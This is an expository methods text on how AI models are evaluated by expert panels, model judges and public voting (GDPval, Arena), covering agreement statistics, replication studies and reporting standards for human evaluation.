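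## Published evaluations: expert panels and public voting

Most organisers run one protocol once, so a single case can't show how the results would differ under another protocol. Each case is still evidence of what a thorough review requires, how often real reviewers agree, and how much organisers disclose. GDPval, OpenAI's October 2025 test of models on professional work, is an example described in unusual detail.

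### What GDPval compared

GDPval compares each model's work with a human professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals, with 14 years' experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work and to supply the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the published results cover a public subset of 220, five per occupation. Reviewers from the same occupation saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled work products, and ranked them, so a win means that an expert preferred the model's work to the professional's.

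Each model attempted every task three times, and three reviewers judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task, 1,980 per model, and 13,860 for all seven models. At more than an hour per comparison and the study's minimum pay of $40 an hour, the reviews would cost more than $550,000.

Nine verdicts on one task are not independent, because a task that suits the model tends to produce several good results. If the correlation between verdicts on the same task is 0.4, the 1,980 comparisons provide as much information as about 470 independent ones. One comparison per task would have given 220, so making nine times as many comparisons roughly doubled the information. The repeated comparisons also let the researchers measure agreement, and new tasks would have been expensive because each takes a professional about seven hours to complete.

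Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as the professional's or better. With the same assumed correlation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 52%. The first version of the paper described this result as "just over half" of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected this to "just under half", although the interval includes values on both sides of 50%.

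The 47.6% counts ties as successes. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, notes that the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 50% would appear to match professionals only on the wins-plus-ties rate, which would be 50%.

Patwardhan and colleagues gave more detail about the people involved in the later version of the paper, published at a 2026 machine-learning conference. Those people worked mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. About one applicant in ten qualified, and no author served as a reviewer. Staff monitored how long people took and flagged careless work. The researchers also state that they did not randomise "items". If they mean the order of the tasks, the lack of randomisation matters little once every task has its verdicts, but stopping early would have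 left an unrepresentative set of reviewed tasks.

### How blind the reviewers were

The researchers acknowledge that style could reveal which model wrote a file, even without model names on the files. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Reviewers guessing the source of an output is a bigger problem when a model is compared with a person. To tell two models apart, a reviewer has to know the style of each. In GDPval, a reviewer only has to suspect that one of the two documents came from an AI. A reviewer who distrusts AI might then mark that document down, and one who is impressed by AI might mark it up. If reviewers shared either attitude, it would bias the result.

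Editing the documents to hide their origin would remove some of the formatting and slide layout, which reviewers were supposed to judge as part of professional work and on which Claude did especially well. A better check would be to ask reviewers, after each verdict, which document they thought a person had made. If models did much worse when reviewers guessed correctly, recognition might be affecting the results. But reviewers might also guess correctly more often when the model's work is poor, so the researchers would have to compare documents of similar quality.

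### How much the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score $H$ of 1 if the reviewer preferred the model's work, 0 if the reviewer preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two reviewers of the same attempt as the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Two matching verdicts score 1, opposite preferences score 0, and a tie against a preference scores 0.5. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. The researchers also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, whose agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%. They describe this as within 5% of human agreement.

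Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. With the 40/10/50 split above, two people giving random verdicts would differ by 0.49 on average and so score 51% on this index. The corrected agreement between experts is (0.708 − 0.51) / 0.49, or 0.40. If the automated grader's verdicts divide in the same way, its corrected agreement with the experts is 0.30, so the gap looks larger than the uncorrected five points in 71.

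The correction depends heavily on how experts' preferences split between the professional's work and the model's. The 70.8% figure combines results for models of very different strength, and experts preferred the professional's work far more often when the model was weak.

| Model wins / ties / loses | Agreement by chance | Experts with each other, corrected | Automated grader with experts, corrected |
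|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 10 / 50 | 51% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 30 / 10 / 60 | 55% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 20 / 10 / 70 | 63% | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the least capable models and attribute this to weak work being easier to distinguish from a professional's. But raw agreement rises when most verdicts favor the same side, even if reviewers can't identify the exceptions. Coding the verdicts by a randomly assigned label instead of by source would give about 0.41 in all three rows, because the experts' shared preference for the professional's work would then count toward their score.

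The researchers explain that they did not use kappa or alpha because these are "less directly applicable" to ordered scores. This objection is fair for the standard forms of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, which treat a win and a tie as being as far apart as a win and a loss. It does not apply to Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle ordered and missing verdicts. Correcting the GDPval index for chance gives almost exactly Krippendorff's alpha with $|H_1 - H_2|$ as the distance between two verdicts.

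The index also does not show what kind of disagreement occurred. If each expert calls a tie on 10% of attempts, an average of 70.8% could mean that two experts contradict each other outright on 29% of attempts, or on as few as 19%, with ties accounting for the rest. A table of how often each combination of verdicts occurred would provide this information and let readers calculate any coefficient they prefer.

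The comparison with the automated grader excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not handle, and any attempts for which it returned no valid score. The grader also agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's more capable models, which the researchers link to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. The average agreement of 65.7% is therefore a poor guide to how the grader would perform on a new OpenAI model.

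### How organisers grade GDPval now

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs another widely followed version of the test, GDPval-AA, which uses the same 220 tasks but no human experts. According to a November 2026 version of the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts each task once, and a model judge compares the result with another model's. The judge for each comparison comes from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Gemini always judges comparisons with audio or video. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an earlier edition used only Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

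Artificial Analysis fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points, so on the Elo scale a model rated 1,700 would be expected to win about 64% of comparisons with it. The software first spreads comparisons evenly, then concentrates on models with similar ratings.

Unlike the original study, these ratings show only how models compare with one another, not whether any of them matches a professional, because professionals' work is no longer in the comparison. Using judges from three companies reduces the influence of each judge's preference for its own family of models, but each comparison gets only one verdict, so the ratings can't show how often the three judges would agree. A "GDPval score" can therefore be either a percentage based on experts' verdicts or a rating based on model judges' verdicts, and the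 two can't be converted into each other.

### Four smaller studies from 2026

GDPval's budget is unusually large. Four smaller studies show what organisers with fewer resources disclose, although only the first asked people to choose between two responses.

The first round of Zhang and Su's drama study was complete, as each of the 96 pairs received five verdicts. Fleiss' kappa was 0.558. The published votes were unanimous on 54 pairs, while 20 pairs had four matching verdicts, 21 had three, and one split 2–2–1. By these counts, two reviewers of the same pair agreed about 76–78% of the time.

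In 30 of the 96 pairs, the researchers had deliberately damaged one of the two scripts, for example by making the dialogue less natural. Most reviewers noticed the intended loss of quality in 27 of these pairs, which is some evidence that they were accurate as well as consistent. The second round suggests that the damaged scripts did not make agreement look better than it would be on ordinary pairs. It had no damaged scripts, and two reviewers gave the same verdict about 79–81% of the time. All five reviewers agreed on 81 of its 135 pairs, four agreed on 33, and three agreed on 21. However, the reviewers had more practice by then, and the same five people gave all the verdicts in both rounds.

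In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to decide whether AI-written software workflows were valid. Two authors checked 100 of the workflows between them without seeing the judge's verdicts. One labelled 82 and the other 40, so only 22 had two labels. They agreed on 20 of the 22 (90.9%), with a kappa of 0.818, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

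With 22 items, the 95% confidence interval for raw agreement runs from about 72% to 98%. The model judge had passed half of the sample and failed the other half, so chance agreement is close to 50%. The interval for kappa is therefore roughly 0.44 to 0.95, and one more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.73. Both reviewers had helped design the system, so outsiders working only from written instructions might agree less. Iyer and colleagues describe the exercise as a blind consistency check, which seems right.

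In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) asked whether later astronomy papers had answered each AI-written research question, partly addressed it, posed it independently or ignored it. A non-expert and a professional annotation team each labelled all 90 questions. They agreed on 41–44% of labels, with a kappa of 0.17. Allowing for sampling variation, the true kappa probably lies between about 0.02 and 0.32, so that variation doesn't explain the low value.

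Five model judges labelled the same items. Their kappas with the professional team ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, so they matched the team at least as well as the non-expert did. Two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. If Mao had tested only whether models agreed, the labels would have looked over three times as reliable as they did with people. Mao concludes that the categories are too vague, and that percentages such as "39% answered" depend on who did the labelling. Comparisons between question-writing systems were more stable. Switching between three model judges removed some of the differences but reversed none.

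The fourth study had problems with both coverage and blinding. *GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise the same abstract pattern, such as recursion, in pictures, stories and mathematical statements. Human reviewers checked whether 125 of the 405 items (31%) expressed the intended patterns. Coverage ranged from 20% of the illustrated scenes to 90% of the simple diagrams. Each reviewed item had only one reviewer, so agreement cannot be measured.

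Reviewers chose the intended pattern for 84% of the items they saw. Weighting the four kinds of item by how many of each there are in the full set lowers this to 82%. But reviewers worked through only the first part of each list, and nobody knows whether the rest is similar. If it isn't, the figure for all 405 items could be anywhere from 26% to 95%.

The reviewers could also see the models' answers, and nearly always chose from a shortlist of four patterns. For most kinds of item, the shortlist gave priority to patterns the models had chosen. A separate model reviewer, which saw neither the models' answers nor the intended label, singled out the intended pattern in 39% of all 210 scenes, while the human reviewers did so in 79% of the first 42. The difference could come from the visible answers, the shortlist, easier scenes among the first 42, or a weakness of the model reviewer. Zhang and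 colleagues disclose all these conditions, but the 84% is still weak evidence.

| Study | What reviewers judged | Items reviewed | Items with two or more reviewers | Kappa between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Su, first round | Which of two scripts is better | 96 of 96 | 96 | 0.558 |
| Iyer and colleagues | Whether a workflow is valid | 100 of 100 | 22 | 0.818 |
| Mao | What became of a research question | 90 of 90 | 90 | 0.17 |
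| Zhang and colleagues | Which pattern an item expresses | 125 of 405 | 0 | Cannot be calculated |

The highest kappa comes from the smallest overlap set, and the lowest from a study in which both reviewers labelled everything. The cases differ so much in their tasks, reviewers, number of possible answers and how the researchers chose the items that they can't show that the workflow reviewers were the best, that five reviewers work better than two, or that professionals work better than authors. They do show that a kappa means little without the size of the overlap set and an account of what the reviewers could see.

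### Public voting without a plan

Arena doesn't assign pairs to reviewers or set a total in advance, so judgement completion, pair coverage and the full-review rate are undefined. Visitors can also read two responses and leave without voting. If people vote mainly when they notice a clear difference, the votes will make models look further apart than they are, and readers can't detect this bias from the number of votes.

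Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 paper on the site that its visitors were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models. Of the conversations they analysed, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language exceeded 2%. The votes don't measure whether nurses or accountants would prefer the same model for their own work. GDPval comes closer to measuring that.

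Each pair normally gets only one vote, so the votes can't be used to measure agreement. Chiang and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to judge samples of comparisons that visitors had already voted on. Visitors agreed with these experts 72–83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. This suggests that most visitors were voting seriously. But the samples compared GPT-4-Turbo with clearly weaker models, and agreement would probably be lower on comparisons between two models near the top of today's ranking.

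Critics have also suspected that visitors reward long, heavily formatted answers. Arena responded in 2024 with "style control", which adds the length and formatting of both responses to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates each model's strength with those features held equal. Length had the largest effect. Some small models with long answers fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment relies on existing votes, not on an experiment that varied length alone. If longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information, style control removes some of the credit for that information as well as the credit for padding.

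### Private tests and uneven sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of Arena, found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers were at the AI company Cohere.

Choosing the highest of several scores favours versions that scored well by chance. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and each score has a 95% interval of ±10 points, like the leader's in one snapshot of the ranking. The highest score will then be about 10 points too high on average. Those 10 points correspond to an advantage of only about 1.5 percentage points in win rate, but they exceed the seven-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

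Arena disputed several of the paper's figures and this reasoning. It replied that the versions differ in quality, so a company that picks the best one has found a better model, not just a lucky score. It also said that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Selection does inflate a score, but only to the extent that the differences between versions' scores are noise, and new votes after release gradually correct it. If the site collects as many votes after release as it had before and averages the two sets, the inflation falls by half. Using only the votes cast after release would remove it.

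The defence fails if the tested model is not the one released to the public. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, and it ranked second. When Arena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own rules.

Singh and colleagues also found that votes were unevenly distributed. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. More votes make a model's score more precise, which is not unfair in itself, but companies can also train on the data, which is a more serious concern. In one experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts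 rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain may reflect better general ability or better adaptation to Arena's visitors, and it is impossible to tell which from a ranking based only on their votes.

Arena's current policy is to show public models about equally often. This evens out sampling across models but not across companies, because a company with ten models on the site will still collect about ten times as much data as a company with one.

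### How few votes can change the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast way to find the votes whose removal would most affect a ranking. In a set of about 57,000 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the first- and second-placed models, both versions of GPT-4. But changing the leader on MT-Bench, where experts judged responses to carefully written prompts, required removing about 3% of the judgements.

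This result is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes, and deleting two at random would almost never have the same effect. The two leaders were also nearly tied. If one model leads another by 501 votes to 499, deleting three of its wins puts it behind. The confidence intervals would already have shown that contest to be undecided.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, though. Suppose a model wins 502,000 of a million votes. That lead is four standard errors from a tie, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Yet removing 4,001 of its wins, or 0.4% of all the votes, would reverse it. If a small group of enthusiasts or automated accounts had cast those votes, the interval would not reflect that. The deletion test shows how much a small number of bad votes could distort the result.

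Such votes are a realistic threat because Arena's blinding is imperfect. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), showed that an attacker could identify which model had written a response with more than 95% accuracy, then vote consistently for a favourite. In an offline simulation of the site, about a thousand such votes were enough to change the ranking. Some of the site's developers took part in the study. Arena already limited how often people could vote and screened for automated accounts, and the researchers worked with it on further defences that make an attack more expensive.

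## Surveys of published papers and attempts to repeat them

Surveys of published papers count which details researchers disclose. This gives a broader view than a few closely described evaluations, which can't show what most researchers do. Attempts to repeat past evaluations test whether a second group of reviewers reaches the same result.

### What researchers disclosed in 284 papers

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main language-technology conferences of 2023 to 2025. They used votes from three language models to pick out 1,891 that appeared to involve both long machine-written texts and human evaluation. They then drew 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, read them by hand, and kept the 284 that met both conditions. They left out work on translation and code.

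They checked each paper for 20 details that help a reader interpret or repeat an evaluation. Not every detail applies to every study, but they expected most authors to give 15 or 16. The median was 7. Only five papers had more than 13, and none had all 20.

| Detail | Share of papers that include it |
|---|---|
| What qualities reviewers judged | 98% |
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of reviewers | 77% |
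| Instructions to reviewers | about 50% |
| Agreement between reviewers | 46% |
| How the authors resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of judgements | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Filtering of the collected data | 6% |
| Power analysis to set the sample size | 0% |

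Some of the papers that gave no agreement figure had only one reviewer, but even among papers with several reviewers, only 51% gave a figure. Mei and colleagues also reported in an earlier draft that only 17% of papers state how many items the agreement figure covers. A kappa means little without that number.

The readers gave credit for any information, however sketchy, so the table overstates how many papers explain these points adequately. It may also understate how often researchers took these steps, because a team that removed careless reviewers without mentioning it looks the same in the survey as a team that kept everyone.

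### What a typical sample can detect

The median sample was 170 items (range 10 to 23,040), and the median number of reviewers was three. If a study of two models collects 170 independent judgements without ties, then by the budget formula it can reliably detect only a win rate of about 62% or more. If people actually prefer one model 56% of the time, such a study has about a 35% chance of finding a significant difference.

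This is a rough guide, because the figure of 170 items covers every form of human evaluation, and only 22% of the papers used pairwise comparison. If three reviewers judge each of 170 pairs, and verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.4, the smallest detectable win rate falls to about 60%. But authors often compare a new system with several rivals. If 170 judgements are split equally among three match-ups, each gets about 57, and only win rates above 70% are reliably detectable. Under any of these assumptions, a typical study is too small to reliably detect the small differences that are common between leading models.

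### How far to trust the counts

Mei and colleagues checked agreement between their own readers on only five papers, the last batch of the training period, so one confusingly written paper would make up a fifth of the test. Three contributors each answered 155 questions about these papers, for comparison with the lead authors' answers. Reported agreement on multiple-choice questions with a single answer rose from 59% (kappa 0.24) in the earlier draft to 69% (kappa 0.52) in the later preprint. There were only 90 such answers to compare, so about nine of them account for the ten-point rise in raw agreement.

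After training, one person read each paper, although a lead author rechecked 105 of those read by other people. Readers are unlikely to have often credited papers with details that weren't there, given the low percentages in the table: they found data filtering in only 6% of papers and power analysis in none. They could more easily have missed details, because a fifth of the papers describe the human evaluation only in an appendix. But even if they missed a third of the papers that mention filtering, the true share would be only 9%. Sampling error is about six percentage points either way for the 46% of papers that reported agreement.

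The median of 170 is less certain than it looks, because the number of items is hard to extract from a paper. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had two people independently record details of the same human judging tasks. The two people gave the same number of items only 49% of the time. The researchers had set aside 20 of their 61 papers, either because readers couldn't settle how many tasks the paper contained or because its structure was too complex. Agreement on an ordinary sample might therefore be lower.

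### Wider surveys

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used the remaining 41 papers to test how well language models read papers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the settled answers about as well as two people matched each other, with an alpha of 0.61 compared with 0.59. They then used it to extract 2,667 judging tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The tasks included labelling datasets as well as evaluating models.

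Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported the number of items for 86% of tasks, almost the same as the 85% that Mei and colleagues found. Papers provided instructions for 34% of tasks, compared with about half in Mei and colleagues' results, probably partly because Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted instructions only if someone could realistically repeat the task with them. Papers mentioned training for reviewers for only 19% of tasks.

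Researchers documented human judgements less fully when they used them to evaluate models than when they used them to build datasets. This is odd, because a paper's main claim often depends on the evaluation. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021, and in 2022 the organisers of these conferences introduced a checklist for authors that covers human judging. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement after that, and later progress was slower. Progress might have slowed even without the checklist, and their data can't show whether it would have.

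The share of papers that include human evaluation has also fallen. In Mei and colleagues' counts, the number of papers on long texts with human evaluation rose from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, but the total number of papers on long texts grew faster, so the share with human evaluation was 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract details from 3,334 papers on text generation and also found human evaluation in 43% of papers from 2025, down from 51% in 2020. Model judges appeared in 46% of the 2025 papers, but only 16% checked a model judge against people. As a smaller share of papers collect human judgements, the remaining judgements matter more, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting in papers that used human verdicts to check a model judge.

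The surveys by Mei and colleagues (37 questions) and Kunilovskaya and colleagues (26 categories) both record how many items were judged, but not how many judgements the researchers had planned. A reader who sees 170 can't tell whether the plan was 170 or 300. The surveys therefore can't show how often authors report both numbers, or how common unfinished review is.

Surveys of this kind measure only what authors wrote down. However well or badly an evaluation was documented, the only way to find out whether its result holds is to run it again with another panel.

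### Finding evaluations that can be repeated

The largest effort to repeat published human evaluations is ReproHum, a UK-funded project involving laboratories in several countries. Its organisers also ran open calls for repetitions, named ReproGen in 2021 and 2022 and ReproNLP from 2023 to 2025.

Anya Belz, Craig Thomson and their colleagues had trouble finding evaluations to repeat. In their 2023 paper *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, they reported that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, citing this work and a later study, write that the missing information is usually about the reviewers, materials, instructions and procedures.

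In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024), Thomson, Ehud Reiter and Belz reported flaws in every experiment that the project did select. Some teams had made coding errors, such as loading the wrong system's outputs for reviewers to judge. Others had excluded participants or responses without a rule fixed in advance, or published numbers that did not match their own data. A survey that checks only what papers report would miss most of these flaws, because a clearly stated sample size can still be wrong.

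Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, ran into several of these difficulties when repeating a study they considered well documented. In the original study, reviewers checked software that flags words a machine translation has left out or added. The judging interface no longer ran because some of the programs it depended on were no longer available, and the repetition was possible only because the original authors had kept a working copy. The script for the results also had a bug. When a sentence contained several flagged passages, each verdict overwrote the one before, so 54 of the original study's 1,469 verdicts were lost. Neither the original authors nor their readers knew these verdicts were missing, though restoring them changed little.

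The repeat supported the main conclusion that the software was better at flagging omissions than additions, but it did not reproduce the size of the effect. The original reviewers had confirmed 36% of the flagged omissions, measured by words (confidence interval 33% to 40%), while the new reviewers confirmed 14%. Yet the new reviewers agreed with each other slightly more than the original ones had on whether a flagged passage was correctly translated (a kappa of 0.60 against 0.53). Two reviewers can agree well with each other and still judge differently from another pair, and an ordinary confidence interval does not account for this.

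### How often results held

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report on the latest and probably last round, in which laboratories carried out eight repetitions of six experiments. To compare studies, they check whether the same system came out ahead in each pair of systems, and they measure how far the scores moved using a statistic called CV*. For an original and one repetition, CV* is almost exactly the gap between the two scores as a percentage of their average, with both scores measured from the bottom of the scale. Belz and colleagues treat values up to about 10 as good, 10 to 30 as medium and anything higher as poor.

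| What reviewers judged | Rankings of two systems that held | Average CV* |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary is most and least informative | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Which paraphrase is closer in meaning, first repetition | 6 of 6 | 5 |
| Which paraphrase is closer in meaning, second repetition | 6 of 6 | 5 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 3 of 3 | 26 |
| Which of two summaries is better, first repetition | 1 of 1 | 43 |
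| Which of two summaries is better, second repetition | 0 of 1 | 23 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 6 of 15 | 30 |
| Whether a scientific definition contains an error | 1 of 3 | 59 |

Five of the eight repetitions reproduced the complete order of the systems, and 29 of the 41 individual rankings stayed the same. A repetition can reproduce the order without reproducing the scores. In the study of children's stories, the new reviewers gave every system a lower score but ranked all three in the same order as the original reviewers had. That result would be good enough for someone choosing a system, but not for someone who needs the scores themselves.

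Chance could explain the split result for the two summarising systems. With ties excluded, the published averages imply that one system, MemSum, won about 60% of comparisons in the original study, 55% in the first repetition and 48% in the second. Each study had only 63 to 67 comparisons per question. If MemSum's true win rate were 54%, about a quarter of studies that size would put the other system ahead.

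A larger sample makes the order of the models more stable but does not guarantee that a repeated study will again find a significant difference. If people prefer one model 56% of the time, a repetition with 170 independent judgements will put that model ahead about 94% of the time, but the difference will be significant only about 35% of the time. Researchers who report that a result "failed to replicate" should therefore say whether the order changed or the difference was not significant.

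For scientific definitions, the original pair of reviewers agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' outputs contained errors, while the new pair put the figures at 57%, 51% and 54%. Each system had at least 100 definitions, so sampling error is far too small to explain the change from 16% to 57%. The two pairs must have applied different standards or differed in how carefully they checked. Recruiting more reviewers might have helped with this, unlike collecting more definitions.

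Belz and colleagues list 26 repeated experiments from the three years of ReproNLP. They class the CV* values of 8 as good, 13 as medium and 5 as poor. In one of the medium group, *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had people rank three explanations for fact-checking verdicts for each of 40 claims. They found slight variation but the same main conclusions, so a medium value need not mean that a finding was wrong. CV* can also be high for rare events when the absolute difference is small. If one panel counts 0.2 errors per text and another counts 0.6, CV* is about 100, although the panels differ by only 0.4 errors per text. In two of the experiments with the worst values, reviewers had to count things.

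The project chose these 26 experiments for suitability, and the original authors had agreed to help and supplied detailed information, so the experiments are not a random sample of published work. Evaluations whose authors never replied might do worse when repeated.

### What the repeatable studies had in common

Belz and colleagues note that comparing outputs gave more repeatable results than scoring them separately, with an average CV* of 16 against 23. But two scoring studies with very poor repeatability raise the second average, and the medians show no advantage for comparisons (20, against 18 for separate scores). CV* also favours comparisons somewhat, because a strict panel can lower every system's score but can't make every system lose a comparison.

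The evidence for using more reviewers is somewhat better. Of the 14 experiments that Belz and colleagues count as having seven or more reviewers, 13 had a CV* below 23. But three experiments with only three reviewers did even better, with values below 10, and nobody assigned the number of reviewers at random. Large panels may also have been given easier questions, and Belz and colleagues observe that simple tasks tended to repeat better than demanding ones.

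When human studies contradicted each other, Belz and colleagues gave language models the same task and checked which study the models' results matched. For the scientific definitions, the models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' outputs, which puts the systems in the same order as the original study did. Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original is more likely to be right, but stress that the new reviewers may have been unusual rather than careless. However, the models may share mistakes. Whether a definition contains an error is a factual question, so specialists could settle it by checking the definitions on which the two pairs of reviewers differed.

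## Reporting standards and the claims a partial review can support

Readers can assess an unfinished review only if they know how many judgements the organisers planned, how many they collected and why the rest are missing. Two detailed checklists for human evaluation of language models omit the planned number. Standards in medicine and survey research cover all three points.

### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

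Laboratories in the ReproGen and ReproNLP rounds described their experiments on a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, so that each repetition would match its original. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, present the third version. It has 62 questions, and authors answer 21 of them again for each quality that reviewers judge. A study of accuracy, depth and overall preference therefore needs 104 answers. These are the parts that bear on an unfinished review:

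| Subject | What authors enter |
|---|---|
| Sample | How many outputs per system at least one reviewer judged, how the authors selected them, and the result of any power analysis |
| Reviewers | How many people's judgements count towards the results, and their recruitment, expertise, payment and training |
| Exclusions | Whether the authors dropped reviewers or single judgements that failed quality checks, and how the checks worked |
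| Aggregation | How the authors turned raw judgements into published scores |
| Agreement | The measure and the score, both between reviewers and for one reviewer judging twice |

Authors also state whether any of the researchers served as reviewers, which readers would want to know before relying on a high kappa.

The form's question about the sample counts outputs judged "by at least one evaluator", and its question about reviewers leaves out anyone the authors later excluded. In the invented study of models X and Y, three reviewers gave ten of 18 planned judgements on six pairs. The correct answers are five outputs per system and three reviewers. A reader who multiplied these numbers would expect 15 judgements and would not know about the sixth pair. The comparison of models A and B stopped after 210 of 300 pairs, so the correct answer for its sample is 210, the same as for a study that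 planned and completed 210 pairs.

None of the form's 62 questions is about how many judgements the authors planned, collected or removed, how many reviewers judged each output, or how many outputs the agreement score covers. Careful authors could add these numbers in the free-text boxes, but the form doesn't prompt them to.

Preregistration would partly fill the gap. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment and updating it afterwards if details such as the number of reviewers changed. Anyone with both versions could compare the planned number of outputs with the actual one. However, authors download the completed form to their own computers, so the first version may be lost unless they register it publicly. A simpler solution would be to add a few questions to the form about how many judgements the organisers planned, collected and removed, how many pairs ended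 up with none, and why.

### The 20 criteria as a checklist

The 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for in published papers also work as a checklist, and a much shorter one.

| Part of the study | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Task | Qualities judged; reasons for choosing them; earlier work supporting the choice; instructions to reviewers |
| Design | Number of reviewers; number of items; power analysis; recruitment platform; rules on who could take part; quality checks; judging interface; payment; ethics review |
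| Analysis | Reviewers' backgrounds; agreement; number of items behind the agreement figure; how the authors resolved disagreements; data filtering; standard error or confidence interval; limitations |

This list includes the number of items used to calculate the agreement figure, which HEDS 3.0 omits. But, like HEDS 3.0, it has no entry for the number of judgements planned.

Mei and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they read fewer papers for their survey than planned because the work was so difficult. Their early assignments did not mix papers from different conferences, and some conferences remained over-represented even though they corrected this midway. ACL 2024 papers make up 38% of the 356 sampled, but only 17% of those that passed the survey's filters across the six conferences. If ACL authors reported more or less than others, the survey's overall percentages are skewed towards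 their reporting practices. Weighting by conference could correct this. The footnote does not give the original target, and none of the 20 criteria would have required Mei and colleagues to mention the change.

Conference checklists have gaps too. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) identified 22 recurring concerns about evaluation in 257 papers from four decades. The institutional checklists it examined did not explicitly cover many of these concerns.

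### How medicine accounts for missing patients

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients drop out of trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should include, along with a diagram that tracks participants through the trial. Researchers should report how many people they assigned to each treatment, how many received it and how many they analysed, as well as "losses and exclusions after randomisation, together with reasons". The 2025 edition adds an item on "how missing data were handled in the analysis". Other items cover why a trial stopped and any important changes after it began.

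Organisers of a model comparison can give the same account in a small table. The example below is for models A and B, with invented figures for how the skipped and unreached pairs divide by prompt length.

| | Short prompts | Long prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Not reached by the deadline | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Skipped by reviewers | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Judged | 180 | 30 | 210 |
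| Removed after quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counted in the results | 180 | 30 | 210 |

When reviewers compare two responses side by side, each missing judgement is missing for both models, so columns for different kinds of prompt are more useful than columns for each model. A medical trial would instead have one column per treatment, so readers could see whether more patients left one group than the other. In this table, 70% of the judgements on long prompts are missing, compared with 10% on short ones. A larger study could also give a row to each reviewer.

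The reasons reviewers skip pairs matter as much as the number they skip. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* notes that trial participants excluded after allocation are unlikely to be representative of everyone in the study. Skipped pairs are likewise unlikely to be representative of all the pairs under review.

### Planning the overlap set

A separate medical standard, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), covers studies of agreement. It was published in 2011 and has 15 items. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) reproduces them in full. When describing the plan, authors are to "state the determined number of raters, subjects/objects, and replicate observations", and when reporting results, to "state the actual number of raters and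 subjects/objects which were included". In a model comparison, following these two items would mean reporting both the planned and the actual size of the overlap set.

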